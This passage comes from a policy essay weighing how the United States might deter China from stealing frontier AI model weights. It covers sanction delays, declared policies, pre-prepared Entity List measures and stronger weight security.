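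Dollar figures don't capture everything a government weighs. It may care more about avoiding embarrassment before a state visit than about $100 million, as Xi apparently did in 2015. It may also value a model that finds weaknesses in an enemy's networks at far more than it cost to train.

### Slow penalties and short leads

Chinese models have trailed the American frontier by about seven months on average since 2023, according to Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs*. If that gap holds, a thief who stole the newest American model would be about that far ahead of what Chinese developers could otherwise provide.

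Most American penalties have taken longer than that to arrive. The delays given earlier are counted from the first wide public report, but a thief benefits from the day he copies the files. The SolarWinds sanctions came about 13 months after the operation began. The officers who stole from Westinghouse in May 2010 were indicted four years later. The Treasury breach is the exception, since sanctions followed within a couple of months at most.

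o3 is a good illustration. It reached Los Alamos in May 2025, so by the seven-month average Chinese developers should have had something similar around the end of that year. Had a spy copied it on arrival, and had prosecutors taken as long as they did over the Energy Department intrusions, the response would have come in May 2027, nearly a year and a half after the model stopped being special.

Delay weakens deterrence less than this suggests. A government that discounts future costs at 5% a year should treat a certain $10 billion penalty two years away as equal to about $9.1 billion today. US willingness to impose the penalty fades faster. Two years after the theft, US officials would have to risk a trade dispute over a model that anyone could by then match, and they would have newer intrusions to worry about.

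Delay would, however, undermine measures meant to stop the thief from benefiting, such as cutting off American cloud services to the company that runs the stolen model. These measures only work while the model still gives the thief an advantage, so the United States would have to impose them within seven months.

A short lead also makes theft less tempting. If seven months' advantage were worth $200 million to the thief, the break-even penalty in the starting case would fall from $10 billion to $2 billion. That is still far above any penalty the United States has imposed on China for hacking.

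### The objection that weights are not ordinary files

Someone might object that the old cases are a poor guide because weights are unlike anything spies stole in those cases. A clearance file is useful only after an analyst has found the right person in it and an officer has approached him, and an aircraft design is useful only with factories to build it. *Certified Safe* calls access to the weights "functionally equivalent to having trained the model oneself", without the expense. The thief can use the model the same week, perhaps to write software for breaking into the victim's other systems. A government that saw this would surely respond faster and more harshly than it did to the theft of personnel records.

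The objection is right about the harm, but harm is weak evidence that the United States would respond. It imposed no public penalty on China for the OPM theft, which also did lasting harm, and stealing weights would not weaken China's control over rare earths.

A state that stole a model would also need computing capacity to run it. Just Security cites a Federal Reserve analysis from October 2025 that gave the United States about 74% of the world's high-end AI computing capacity and China about 14%. China's share is more than enough for an intelligence service to run one model for its own hackers, but it would constrain a company trying to serve hundreds of millions of customers or a laboratory that wanted the model to carry out research on a large scale.

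The objection becomes much stronger if a model can do most of the work of building its successor. The lead could then last longer than seven months, because the thief could use the stolen model to develop a better one, as in the *AI Emergency Preparedness* scenario. The theft would be worth far more to the thief than the original model cost to build. No past intrusion resembles this, and it would be rash to assume that a president who believed it had happened would settle for sanctioning a contractor. But it would also be rash for the United States to count on fear of a harsher response to deter theft if it had never threatened one.

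### Declaring a policy

The United States could change a thief's expectations by saying in advance how it will respond. It has begun to do this for distillation, with Bessent's threat of sanctions (Fedasiuk 2026, *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*). The Model Theft Act would declare that taking a model's capabilities through extraction attacks threatens national security (CNAS 2026). But the threat and the Act would cover an intelligence service that copied weights from a laboratory's supercomputer only marginally, if at all.

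Mahmood (2026), in *China's Campaign to Steal and Sabotage American AI*, treats distillation, direct theft and sabotage as a single Chinese campaign and wants the government to "go on offense" against it. This approach at least avoids the question of who owned the weights. A declared policy could do the same by promising a penalty for stealing any frontier model's weights, whether a company or an agency held them and whatever the thief's purpose. Officials would not have to decide whether a theft was traditional or commercial espionage before they could act.

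The promise would be easier to believe if the United States accepted the same limit. While American models lead, it would give up little by doing so, as with commercial espionage. The limit would be harder to accept for a model that the Chinese army had built for war, which American agencies would want to see. A rule confined to general-purpose models would have a better chance of surviving, because it would leave both sides free to spy on each other's military systems. Hodgson and colleagues make a broadly similar recommendation, that the United States work with its allies to set guardrails for acceptable espionage.

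Declaring a policy does harm if the government doesn't follow it. Goldsmith's complaint about empty threats against Russia would apply even more to a declared policy, because everyone can see when the government fails to carry out a specific threat.

### Preparing sanctions in advance

Officials could also do the slow work before a theft: choosing targets, assembling evidence that the government can publish, and getting agencies to agree. The access clause of January 2025 already gives them the legal power.

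Some measures, such as adding a company to the Entity List, need less evidence than others. The Commerce Department can list a company if it has "reasonable cause to believe", based on specific facts, that the company is acting against American security or foreign policy interests. IAPS says a listing also serves as a warning to cloud providers and chip distributors that dealing with the company is legally risky. For stolen weights, that warning may matter more than the listing itself, because a company needs computing power to run the model.

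Companies can evade listings, however. Kharon, a risk-intelligence firm cited by Just Security, found that listed Chinese technology companies had created new, unrestricted subsidiaries within weeks. A rule that automatically extended restrictions to companies at least half owned by a listed one would have closed this gap, but the United States suspended it until November 2026 as part of the trade truce. Just Security proposes also sanctioning foreign cloud providers that keep serving the offenders.

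Preparing penalties in advance would shorten the delay and probably make a penalty more likely. A president might still choose not to impose one, as the halted sanctions on China's Ministry of State Security suggest. A rare-earth stockpile or a new refinery might do more than another draft order to make a large penalty credible, because it would reduce what the United States stood to lose by imposing one. According to Just Security, the country has no meaningful capacity to separate heavy rare earths and little to fall back on if China restricts supplies for long.

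### Making the theft harder

Denial reduces the thief's expected gain. If he has only a 20% chance of getting the weights out, his expected saving falls from $1 billion to $200 million. Provided that he faces the same risk of a penalty whether he succeeds or fails, the break-even penalty falls from $10 billion to $2 billion. None of the changes to the probabilities in the table lowers it as much, and denial doesn't require a dispute with China. However, a thief can try again, so the defences have to hold repeatedly.

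Defences for model weights are not yet good enough. *Security*, a talk published by the AI safety organisation FAR.AI, warns that developers are not on track to have the option of SL5, the top level on RAND's scale of protection for model weights, which is meant to withstand the most capable states. Government networks are not obviously better. In June 2026, Blaze News' *Too hot to handle* relayed an Associated Press report that Anthropic's Mythos model had found weaknesses in sensitive government systems during a test. Senator Mark Warner, citing the head of the NSA, said the model had broken into "almost all of our classified systems" within hours. His account is second-hand, and a test with official permission may have given the model advantages that a spy would lack. Still, the test gives reason to doubt that weights become safe once the government has them.

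The closed network at Los Alamos rules out the simplest attack, in which a hacker copies files over the internet from abroad, but people could still carry the weights out. The Agent.btz malware crossed a similar gap on portable storage, and an employee with access to the weights could remove them much as OpenAI's representative brought them in. American police could arrest that employee, as they did Linwei Ding, but the state that recruited him might face no penalty beyond the loss of an agent.

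Hodgson and colleagues also want the government to hunt for intruders on its own networks and to use deception more. For model weights, the obvious deception is a decoy model. It would need to be convincing, because a thief can test a model in an afternoon, whereas false documents may take years to expose. A decoy with hidden faults might pass those tests and make the thief doubt everything else it had stolen.

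Better security for model weights could have the unwelcome effect of making countries race harder to build advanced AI. *Increasing model weight security might incentivize racing* points out that winning the race is worth less if rivals can easily steal the winner's weights, but it presents the added incentive only as a plausible effect. The United States and China are already competing hard with imperfect security, so the extra incentive is probably small compared with the benefit of keeping the weights out of a rival's hands.
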